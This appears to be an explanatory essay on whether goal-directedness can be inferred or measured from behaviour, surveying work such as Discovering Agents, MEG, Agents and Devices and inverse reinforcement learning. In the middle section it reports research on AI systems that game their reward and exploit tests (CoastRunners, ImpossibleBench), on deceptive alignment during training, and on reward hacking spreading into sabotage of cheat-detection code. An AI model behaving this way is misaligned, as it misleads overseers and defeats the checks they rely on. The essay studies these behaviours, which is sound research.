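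Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used tests of this kind to define agency in *Discovering Agents*. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe blocks it perfectly without any plan, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

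The test proves little unless the system receives information about the change. If nobody edits the rules stored in the search program, it will keep leaving multiples of four and losing, even though it can plan as well as before. The rule program has no place to store a new rule about who wins. Its designer could fix it by making it subtract one from the number of counters before dividing by four, and presumably would if she heard about the change.

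Kenton and colleagues discuss the same situation with a thermostat. If somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. On their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. Likewise, a policy learned by reinforcement is generally not an agent once training has stopped, but the training process is. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is close to Popa's position, except that the process may be an algorithm that adjusts numbers instead of a person with a purpose.

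### Finding out which goal it is

The same method can help identify the goal. In the smallest example from *Discovering Agents*, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

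pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Suppose the experimenter then changes q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that p falls to 0.25.

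A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would also respond to changes in the ice. To test whether the mouse wants the square itself or only as a means to cheese, the experimenter can make the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese then has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, but a mouse that likes the square still does.

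The counter game needed this test because a network might have learned either to win by taking the last counter or to leave multiples of four. Under the reversed rule, a network whose goal is to win should stop leaving multiples of four, and one whose goal is to leave them should continue. But a network that can't take in the new rule will also continue, whatever its goal.

The results also depend on which variables the investigator includes. If the model of the game includes how many counters each player leaves but not who wins, the procedure will label leaving a multiple of four as the goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and also show that their procedure can treat a human and a robot assistant who share a goal as a single agent. This grouping is a limitation here because a designer and a machine that works as intended also share a goal, and the question is which of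 them made the plan.

The method can still reveal influence that the designer meant to rule out. Some researchers worry that content recommendation systems push users towards extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such models from past users' clicks. If recommended content changed people's opinions in a different way, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people without having been designed to do so.

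### Two ways to depart from the designer's wishes

In specification gaming, a system does very well on the objective its designer gave it but still disappoints the designer. The best-known example comes from OpenAI, which in 2016 described a program it had trained to play CoastRunners, a racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20 percent higher than human players'. The score the designers had chosen explains the circling without supposing that the program had formed a new goal. One could test this explanation by retraining the program with a reward for progress around the course instead, which should make it stop circling.

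A learned goal that departs from the training objective is a different problem. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues considered training that produces a system which is itself an optimiser, searching through possibilities with an objective of its own. As with a network that learned to leave multiples of four, that objective may differ from the designer's without anyone noticing until conditions change. They also described a more worrying case, in which a system that understands it is being trained performs well so that training won't alter its objective. They argued that this could happen but did not demonstrate it.

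*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues, describes a simple example of a goal that carried over wrongly to new conditions. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. They used 100,000 generated levels and rewarded the network only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right. When they tested it on levels with the coin in random places, it still avoided the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It missed the coin less often as they increased the share of training levels with randomly placed coins.

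Running past the coin earns nothing, so this can't be specification gaming. The reward was right, but in the training levels, getting the coin always meant reaching the end. It is less clear what the network had learned, since "reach the end of the level" and "keep going right" both fit its behaviour. The second sounds more like a habit than a goal. Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the trained network alone would probably not count as an agent.

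Both examples are old and involve small systems, but researchers have since run similar tests on language models. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so any model that passed had exploited the tests. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time in one version. Stricter instructions greatly reduced the cheating in some settings, which is evidence that the models' pursuit of a passing result depended partly on what they were told.

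MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked at what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with those tasks. When they asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of cases. But when instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable there, the model still cheated and the wider misbehaviour mostly went away. The same reward had produced different behaviour elsewhere, so the reward alone can't explain that behaviour. Whether the sabotage came from a single learned goal is harder to say. (Disputes about what language model agents intended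 in actual incidents need other kinds of evidence as well.)

The 2026 experiments that disguised the rules of Nim changed how the game was presented but not which moves won. A further experiment could keep the disguise and reverse who wins. A model reproducing the usual solution would then play for the wrong positions. Correct play might mean that the model had worked out the new game, but the reversed version also has a published solution, which the model could be reproducing instead.

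### A master behind the player

Some other definitions of optimisation count a system as optimising for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were scrambled at random. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan shows how this can go wrong. He borrows from a kind of philosophical example in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, not knowing that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

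Filan imagines himself as a fairly good Go player who thinks about the consequences of his moves and tries to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over, and play better, if Filan vanishes or starts playing very badly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win, so by this definition he isn't optimising to win, although he plainly is.

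The definition in *Discovering Agents* avoids this mistake because it depends on whether the player would change his policy if he knew that his moves had different effects, as Filan presumably would. But anyone applying the definition still has to know who is choosing the moves. Suppose the rules change, Filan fails to adapt, and Shin takes over. Someone who sees only the board will see the play adapt and may credit Filan. The same could happen with a program if its operator had a stronger one ready to replace it. And if Filan knew about Shin and cared only about his side winning, he might not bother to play well, so careless moves wouldn't show that he was indifferent to the result.

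A reader of Filan's post defended comparing outcomes. The reader argued that if Filan wanted his side to win by any means, he failed to pursue that goal when he didn't hand over to Shin. He might instead have wanted to win by himself or to have fun. The reader saw that this reply can go too far, since any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way, and suggested allowing only simple goals.

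That still leaves the problem that Filan doesn't know Shin is there. The reader illustrated it with another Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every kind of evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. Someone who looked only at the effects would conclude that she wanted to destroy paintings. To get her goal right, an investigator has to consider what the button would probably do in a world that gave her the same evidence. The answer depends on the investigator's starting assumptions about which worlds are likely. If the investigator uses the same assumptions for everyone, a person with different ones will look foolish. The investigator could instead try to find out what Alice assumed, but can't learn that from her button-pressing alone.

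## Can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Alice may press her button out of habit, so an investigator might ask whether she wants anything from it before asking what she wants. A system's goal-directedness is the extent to which we can explain or predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal. Dennett left the observer to judge when this supposition is worth making, and several research groups have since tried to replace that judgement with a calculation.

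### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting the same behaviour. A device model predicts the system's next action directly from its latest input, using a rule like "if the room is too cold, start heating". An agent model attributes a goal to the system and predicts the action that best serves it. For a falling stone the device model is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is the part of DeepMind's Go program that can play well without search. A device description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

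An agent model might beat a device model only because somebody chose a poor device model. The method therefore takes a large collection of each kind and gives every model a starting weight. M_d is the weighted average of the probabilities that the device models give to the observed behaviour, and M_g is the same average for the agent models. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

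Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent models head for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some rate of error. Their device models choose the next move using only what is in the square ahead and which way the triangle last moved. That gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ different devices, even before allowing for errors.

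Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along a corridor towards the red balloon, facing an empty square each time, with the other balloons behind it. An agent heading for red with error rate ε would do this with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all error rates from zero to one. Red is one of four possible goals, so M_g is about 1/44. The device models have to learn what the triangle does in this situation. Together they give its first step a probability of 1/4, its second 2/5, its third 3/6 and so on, for a product of 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 87 percent. A corner in the corridor would raise this probability, because the device models would have learned nothing yet about what the triangle does there, whereas the agent model already predicts the turn.

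For longer paths, the paper reports the negative natural logarithm of each probability. A lower number means a better prediction, and a number one unit lower means the probability was about 2.7 times as high.

| Path of the triangle | Device models | Agent models |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
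| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The triangle's trip to the magenta balloon favours, by more than 900 to one, the hypothesis that the triangle is an agent. Its trip to the blue balloon does too, even though it took nearly twice as long as necessary, because that balloon is hard to reach and no simple reaction to the next square would have got the triangle there.

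The last two results in the table need more care. For the wall-following triangle, the only goals in the comparison were the four balloons, so the result doesn't test whether it "wants to avoid walls", as people might say. Orseau and colleagues think this description loses its appeal once we notice the simple rule. The goal of avoiding walls might have lost anyway, because it doesn't determine which way to turn. For the random path, the formula gives a 92 percent probability of a device. But giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter at every step would have scored 138.63, better than either collection. The formula assumes that one of the two collections must be right, so it can't show that both are poor.

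The result also depends on how many devices the observer allows. Orseau and his co-authors consider including every device that a computer program could describe, with shorter programs getting more weight. Some of those programs would themselves contain a planner that works out how to reach a goal. Describing an agent as a device would then lengthen the description by at most the length of the planner, so the agent models' advantage could never exceed a fixed amount. Penalising programs that take long to run weakens this limit, but if the agent models aren't also penalised for the time their planning takes, almost anything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising the agent models to compensate. They call their definition of agency relative partly because the probability that a system is an agent depends on what the observer knows and can compute.

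### Better than guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than blind guessing does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ]

The calculation starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Each m is a model of an agent that pursues that utility with a certain degree of success and is otherwise as random as possible. Choosing the most random model, meaning the one with the highest entropy, keeps the observer from assuming anything beyond the goal and the degree of success. D is a decision the system makes, and n is the number of options it has. Log m is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the option the system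 took, and log(1/n) is the same score for random guessing. The sum runs over all the decisions, E averages over the system's actual behaviour, and "max" selects the degree of success that predicts that behaviour best.

Take a mouse at a fork, with cheese on the left or the right. It can tell where the cheese is and turns towards it 80 percent of the time. For a single decision, the model gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the system chooses the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random. With utilities of +1 and −1, the best prediction for this mouse is the model that also turns towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and this requires β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its average score is

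0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

The guesser scores log ½ = −0.69. The difference is about 0.19 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The difference would be 0.69 for a mouse that always turned towards the cheese, which is the maximum with two options, and zero for a mouse that turned either way equally often. This difference is the average evidence from one turn that the mouse isn't choosing at random. At 0.19 nats, one turn multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, but 25 turns would typically multiply them by more than 100.

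A mouse that turned away from the cheese 80 percent of the time would also score 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such regular avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than regular success, though they mention that the score could be given a minus sign instead. Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. This matters because nobody can say whether a mouse values cheese at 1 or at 2.

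If a system can't affect the goal, its score for that goal is zero. Every way of behaving then has the same expected utility, so the only model left is the random one, which does no better than the guesser. A mouse behind glass that always pushes towards the cheese scores zero for getting the cheese, although it might score highly for being near it. By this measure, the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence that it wants to get the cheese, but it may still want to.

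The researchers also calculated scores in CliffWorld, a small grid where a program has to get from one top corner to the other while a wind blows it towards a cliff along the top row. The best policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did, because success was easier and so less remarkable. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9. When a neural network searched for the goal that best predicted the same policies, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The program always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal covering only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the broader goal its designers had set.

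The score also depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the observer expects. A policy that made a random move one time in ten and otherwise chose well scored only 2.4 for the official goal. This is probably because MEG's models make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to err next to the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau's agent models make mistakes at the same rate regardless of the consequences, so they would probably have predicted this policy very well.

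The choice of outcomes matters even more. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, which is the problem of trivial goals that Filan's reader noticed. MacDermott and his colleagues therefore think we would learn little from calculating how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

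At the other extreme, a system may pursue something that nobody thought to measure, and its score will then be misleadingly low.

MEG also does not reliably distinguish a means from an end. In the counter game, a program's move affects who wins only through the number of counters it leaves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the score for the intermediate result is at least as high as the score for the final one, so a program that plays to win will look at least as intent on leaving particular numbers of counters as on winning. The rule program, the search program and the table program also have identical scores, because they make identical moves. MEG can show that the goal of winning predicts their play well, but not which of them contains that goal or who put it there.

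Kenton and colleagues propose changing the game and seeing which programs adapt. Under MEG, a goal may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions and badly elsewhere, a weakness that MacDermott and colleagues think this test might remedy. They also criticise Kenton and colleagues' definition because it gives only a yes or a no and the answer can depend on how the investigator draws the diagram. The mouse at the fork counts as an agent if the investigator labels the cheese's position as part of the environment's mechanism, but not if it is labelled as an ordinary variable.

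### Beliefs that fit together

Another approach tests whether we can consistently treat a machine's internal states as beliefs, rather than comparing predictions. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo et al. (2021) assign a belief to each state and call this interpretation consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires whenever the machine receives new information. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add a goal to the interpretation. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone must act to earn rewards without seeing the full state of the world.) The machine's actions must then also be the best ones given those beliefs and that goal.

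Suppose a machine has a counter that starts at zero. It adds one when it detects a click on the right and subtracts one when it detects a click on the left. It points left when the counter is below zero and right otherwise. We could say that the machine is trying to point at some cheese behind one of two doors, and believes that four clicks in five come from the cheese's side. Each click on the right should then multiply the odds that the cheese is on the right by four. The machine would be 80 percent sure the cheese is on the right when the counter is at one, and 94 percent sure when it is at two. Pointing at the more likely door is the best it can do, so its behaviour fits this goal and belief.

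But everything also fits if the machine believes that only three clicks in five come from the cheese's side, in which case the same two states mean 60 and 69 percent. Or it may be trying to point away from a cat, and believe most clicks come from the side where the cat isn't. It may even believe the clicks are meaningless and not care where it points. Virgo and his co-authors accept that the interpretation is partly a matter of choice.

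The requirement rules out some interpretations. If the counter can't go above one, a second click on the right leaves it unchanged. The first interpretation then fails, because it requires the machine's confidence to rise from 80 to 94 percent. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that this strict standard excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule. A consistent interpretation can still be wrong about the world, since there may be no cheese and no doors. The test requires full knowledge of the machine's internal workings, but its result doesn't depend on how the machine came to exist, such as whether a designer wrote the counter or training produced it.

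McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only outward behaviour, although they assume the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. They treat beliefs and goals as a package of an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. An observer may attribute to the system any package for which its behaviour gives the best chance of succeeding at least once.

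Their main result suggests that agents are hard to identify from behaviour alone. For any system that always responds in the same way to the same history, there is some package of goals and beliefs for which its behaviour is the only best behaviour. The observer can construct such a package by imagining an environment in which doing anything else immediately makes success impossible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) supplies the mathematics. Even a stone can be described as an agent that stays still because it believes moving would be fatal. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge that the method in *Agents and Devices* would have to overcome. The method can partly address it by letting observers give such contrived goals very little weight, but the weights then come from the observer and not from the behaviour.

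Not every alternative is contrived. In the reversed counter game, the rule program continues to leave multiples of four. Its moves fit three explanations: it wants to win and believes the old rules still apply, it knows the new rules and wants to lose, or it wants to leave multiples of four whatever happens.

Beliefs inferred from behaviour can also be misleading when the goal needs only one success. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a system either succeeds on its first step and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y, and it can't tell which has happened. In X a second success would require action A, and in Y a first success requires action B. Even if X is nine times as likely as Y, the system should choose B, because in X it has already achieved its goal. An observer who didn't know this might conclude that the system was almost certain it was in Y.

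McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot rank attributions. They suspect that considering limits on a system's memory and reasoning would help to rank them, since a real machine may be too simple to hold the beliefs that an imaginative observer attributes to it.

### Ability and effort

A mouse may reach the cheese only 80 percent of the time because it has a poor nose, or because it isn't trying very hard. MEG gives both mice the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a system achieves with what its abilities would allow:

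GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of one means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and zero means that it does no better than chance. If a mouse's nose is right 80 percent of the time and the mouse always follows it, the mouse scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If another mouse has a perfect nose but chooses correctly only 80 percent of the time, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

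The researchers tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block was noisy, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, but the model could measure each block any number of times and had information that repeated measurements would help. For an 8-centimetre block, the standard deviation is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements would reduce it to 0.2.

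The researchers tested how well a model could measure by separately asking it to estimate one block's height. They used its errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. If a model's measuring skill should produce towers averaging 17 centimetres but its actual towers average 16, it would score 0.5. If its towers averaged 17, it would score 1, even though it sometimes chose the wrong blocks.

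Another task was to divide blocks of given heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third required the model to build those towers as well, while the program replaced 20 percent of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with excerpts from Wikipedia. The last task combined all the others. The researchers ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks.

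Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, even in tasks with at most five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores but seemed to fall slightly short in the tower-building and combined tasks, though the gap was too small for the researchers to be certain. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how hard current ones try. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

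Everitt and his co-authors describe the shortfall as a lack of willingness, but it could also be a missing ability. Remembering to measure carefully while planning a tower may be a skill in itself, which a test of measuring alone would not detect. The researchers report that the shortfall isn't the same thing as the general decline in performance on long texts, which excludes one such explanation but not all of them. (In practice the distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know how far the model will go to complete a task.)

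Simpler signs of persistence have also been tested, such as whether a model rebuilds a tower after it falls down. The number of repeated measurements is hard to interpret because a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a hundred measurements may reflect great determination or none.

### Cheese, cheddar and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are weaker objections than they seem. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They worry that every mouse then counts as fully directed at the goal, but MEG is zero when all the mouse's choices lead to equally good outcomes. They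 acknowledge this for the missing cheese, and object that zero is then also the highest possible score. That is true, but MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, so it should be zero when the mouse's behaviour can't provide any.

Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want cheese, cheddar, that particular piece, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. If the grid only ever contains cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can separate those two by adding mozzarella, but after each new test, other descriptions will still predict the same moves. For many purposes this is harmless, since someone keeping mice out of a cheese shop doesn't need to know whether they prefer cheddar. It matters when the descriptions predict different behaviour in an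 important situation that hasn't come up yet.

The most relevant example for contests has two mice in a grid with one piece of cheese. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. Suppose mouse A moves away from the cheese while mouse B watches. A may be bluffing to draw B the wrong way, or it may have a poor sense of smell. B needs some view of how A chooses its moves to decide what to do, and A may have taken that view into account.

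MEG doesn't settle whether A wants the cheese. Suppose A gets the cheese half the time if it runs straight there, because B is just as fast. If A starts the wrong way, it can double back and win if B follows, but it loses if B doesn't. Suppose also that A starts the wrong way 80 percent of the time. If B follows 70 percent of the time, starting the wrong way is the better choice, and A appears to want the cheese. If B follows 30 percent of the time, it is the worse choice, and the same moves make A appear to avoid the cheese. MEG is 0.19 in both cases, and only the sign of β changes. To describe a mouse with a poor sense of smell, the observer would need another model, in which A heads for where it thinks the cheese is.

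A counterfactual test would help. If the experimenter takes B away and A goes straight to the cheese, A can smell the cheese and its detour was related to B. If A still goes the wrong way, bluffing is a poor explanation. Someone investigating a single past contest can't run this test, and has to rely on other contests or on what is known about A's sense of smell.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculations quickly become impractical when each player's decisions depend on the other's. Methods that divide such a game into parts and find an equilibrium for each take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, just as a chess position can have a best move even though chess is far too large to solve.

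### Relative to a class of models

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only how a system relates to the framework used to observe it, not an underlying property of the system. One more path from *Agents and Devices* shows how far this is right. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to the green one. When each agent model had to keep the same goal throughout, the agent models scored 92.14 and the device models 64.49, so the triangle looked like a device by an enormous margin. When the agent models could change goals along the way, their score for the same path fell to 30.30, and the triangle looked like an agent by an even larger margin.

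This supports the claim that every measure is relative to a class of models, which is weaker than Rajcic and Søgaard's claim. The two answers are not equally good, because models that let agents change goals predicted the same moves almost 62 units better than models that don't, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result. Allowing changes of goal also has little disadvantage when a system never makes one, so an observer has good reason to prefer the larger class. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no objective measure exists if "objective" means free of any choice of model, but very few statistical measurements would meet that standard either.

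The stronger claim is more plausible where the models fit the behaviour equally well. Watching a system in a grid with only cheddar can't show whether its goal is "cheese" or "cheddar". McGregor and colleagues show that without some restriction on the goals and beliefs an observer may attribute, every predictable system counts as pursuing something. The restriction has to come from something other than the behaviour, such as a preference for simple goals or knowledge of how the system was built. Two observers who restrict the possibilities differently may therefore disagree without either having made a mistake.

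Rajcic and Søgaard would still accept the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. To judge whether an AI system is safe, they would prefer to place it in a realistic simulation with other agents and observe features such as persistence, without first deciding what its goals are. This would reveal behaviour that can't appear in an example as simple as a mouse at a fork. But an observer would still have to decide whether a system that tries the same door a hundred times is persistent or stuck.

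## What does an opponent's play reveal about its goals?

People playing against a system usually assume that it has a goal. Knowing that goal would help them predict the system's next move or find a deal it would accept. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, by looking for a reward that would explain what the agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward and producing behaviour.

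### Tolls and kilometres

Suppose a haulage company uses a program to dispatch its lorries. One day the program chooses a 20-kilometre toll road over a 30-kilometre free road. If it is trying to keep costs down, it must treat the toll as costing less than 10 kilometres of driving. On another day the toll road would save only 4 kilometres, and the program chooses the free road, so it must treat the toll as costing more than 4 kilometres of driving. Both choices fit a toll equivalent to any distance between 4 and 10 kilometres.

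A reward of zero for everything also fits the two choices, because then no choice is better than any other. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives as clearly as possible. One version of this idea would value the toll at 7 kilometres, which makes each choice right by a margin of 3. That is a sensible guess, but the two choices fit a value of 5 equally well. It would be more useful to see what the program does when the toll road saves exactly 7 kilometres.

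All of this assumes that the program chooses well. A careless program might value the toll at 12 kilometres and have taken the toll road by mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. The observer then has to infer two things at once: a reward, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Many pairs give the same behaviour. For the dispatch program they include these:

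| How the program chooses | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the option it likes best | Low costs, with the toll worth 7 kilometres |
| Takes the option it likes least | High costs, with the toll worth 7 kilometres |
| Makes a fixed choice in each situation, whatever it wants | Nothing |
| Takes the option it likes best | To make exactly the choices it makes |

The second pair is the most awkward because, as Mindermann and Armstrong point out, even the opposite of the true reward can explain the behaviour if the observer combines it with a suitable planner.

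Mindermann and Armstrong showed that a reasonable preference for simplicity doesn't single out the true pair, and that some of the pairs it leaves in place would lead to very bad results if somebody acted on them. Most people would reject the last three pairs as contrived, but the second is hardly longer than the first, since it only reverses the reward and then reverses the choice. The third doesn't need a long list of choices, because the true pair is itself a recipe for producing the behaviour. The shortest recipe therefore can't be much longer than the true pair, and adding "and it wants nothing" takes only a few more words.

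Changing the situation helps with the toll, because new choices narrow the range between 4 and 10, but it doesn't help with these pairs. However many situations the observer tries, a planner that has a response ready for each will fit, much like Block's table of conversations. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that the observer needs some assumptions about what is normal or rational, which observation alone can't supply.

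How much this matters depends on what the observer is trying to do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the paper, compares the situation to two theories of gravity that always make the same predictions, so a physicist could use either. Likewise, an opponent who only wants to predict the dispatch program could use either pair. But an engineer trying to help the program achieve its goal would act very differently under the second pair, and anyone asked afterwards what that goal had been would give a different answer.

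Work on opponents therefore usually assumes that the opponent is pursuing its goals and mostly knows how to achieve them. This is reasonable for a system built to compete, although Dr. Nim's equalizer would violate the assumption.

### When the other side reacts

The simplest way to apply inverse reinforcement learning to a contest is to treat every other player as part of the environment. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, using 36 simulated battles from a combat game. The red force always attacked head-on, while the researchers directed the blue force to attack in 12 battles, go round the side in 13 and fall back in 11. They recorded every player's position and health every three seconds and used these records to infer a reward for the blue force. The inference requires trying out other behaviour, so they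 moved one blue player through a recording of the battle, in which the other players didn't respond to it. The inferred rewards still helped tell the three strategies apart.

This is encouraging for someone who already knows which strategies are possible. But red followed the same strategy in every battle, and a real opponent would adapt. Once both sides adapt, how often a player takes an action may be unrelated to how much the player stands to gain from it.

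Suppose the dispatch program can also overload a lorry, and an inspector can weigh it. Overloading gains the company 2 if the inspector misses it and costs the company 6 if he catches it. Weighing costs the inspector 1, and catching an overloaded lorry is worth 4 to him. Each morning, both choose without knowing the other's choice. If the inspector always weighed the lorry, the program would never overload it, so weighing would waste money. If he never weighed it, the program would always overload it, and he would do better to start weighing. The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies.

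Let p be the probability that he weighs the lorry and v the probability that the program overloads it. On average, overloading gains the program

2(1 − p) − 6p = 2 − 8p,

and weighing gains the inspector 4v − 1. In equilibrium both must be zero, because a player who expected to gain from an action would take it every day. This gives p = 1/4 and v = 1/4.

If overloading becomes twice as profitable, so that it gains the company 4 when the inspector misses it, the program's average gain is 4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p, and p rises to 2/5. But v is still 1/4, because the equation that determines it contains only the inspector's cost and reward. The program would also overload one lorry in four if the gain were 0.1 or 60, although the inspector would weigh fewer than 2 percent of lorries in the first case and 91 percent in the second.

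Somebody who inferred from counts of overloaded lorries that two companies were equally tempted could therefore be badly wrong. The count reflects the inspector's incentives. If weighing cost him only 0.5, overloading would fall to one lorry in eight. The inspector's behaviour is better evidence of the program's temptation, since his inspection rate, p, equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. Even then the observer learns only the ratio of the gain to the penalty, and a gain of 20 with a penalty of 60 would lead to the same inspections as a gain of 2 with a penalty of 6.

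These results hold only when both sides are in equilibrium, which the inspector can reach only if he has some idea of what overloading is worth. Suppose the gain doubles and he keeps weighing a quarter of the lorries. Overloading then pays 1.5 a day on average, so the program will overload every day until he responds, and during that time its behaviour does reflect the gain. A sudden change in an opponent's behaviour may therefore reveal more about its goals than years of steady play.

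Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, extended the inverse problem to games using regret, the average amount a player would gain by changing one action for another. If the observer sees both sides, regret can rule out some goals. With inspections and overloading both at one in four, a program with a gain of 2 has no regret, but a program with a gain of 4 would have regret over its legal loads. A program that puts no value on any outcome never has regret, so this method can't rule out that explanation either. Their method lets an opponent forecast play without choosing among the remaining explanations. It takes the most random prediction that involves no more regret than the observed play, whatever the players might value.

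### What mistakes give away

A perfect player in equilibrium gives little away, but real players make mistakes, and costly mistakes are usually rarer than cheap ones. A common way to model this is to let the odds of an action grow with its advantage:

log[v / (1 − v)] = η × (average gain from overloading)

The left side is the log-odds of overloading. The rationality parameter η has the same role as β in the example of the mouse at the fork. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses in this way and allows for the others' mistakes.

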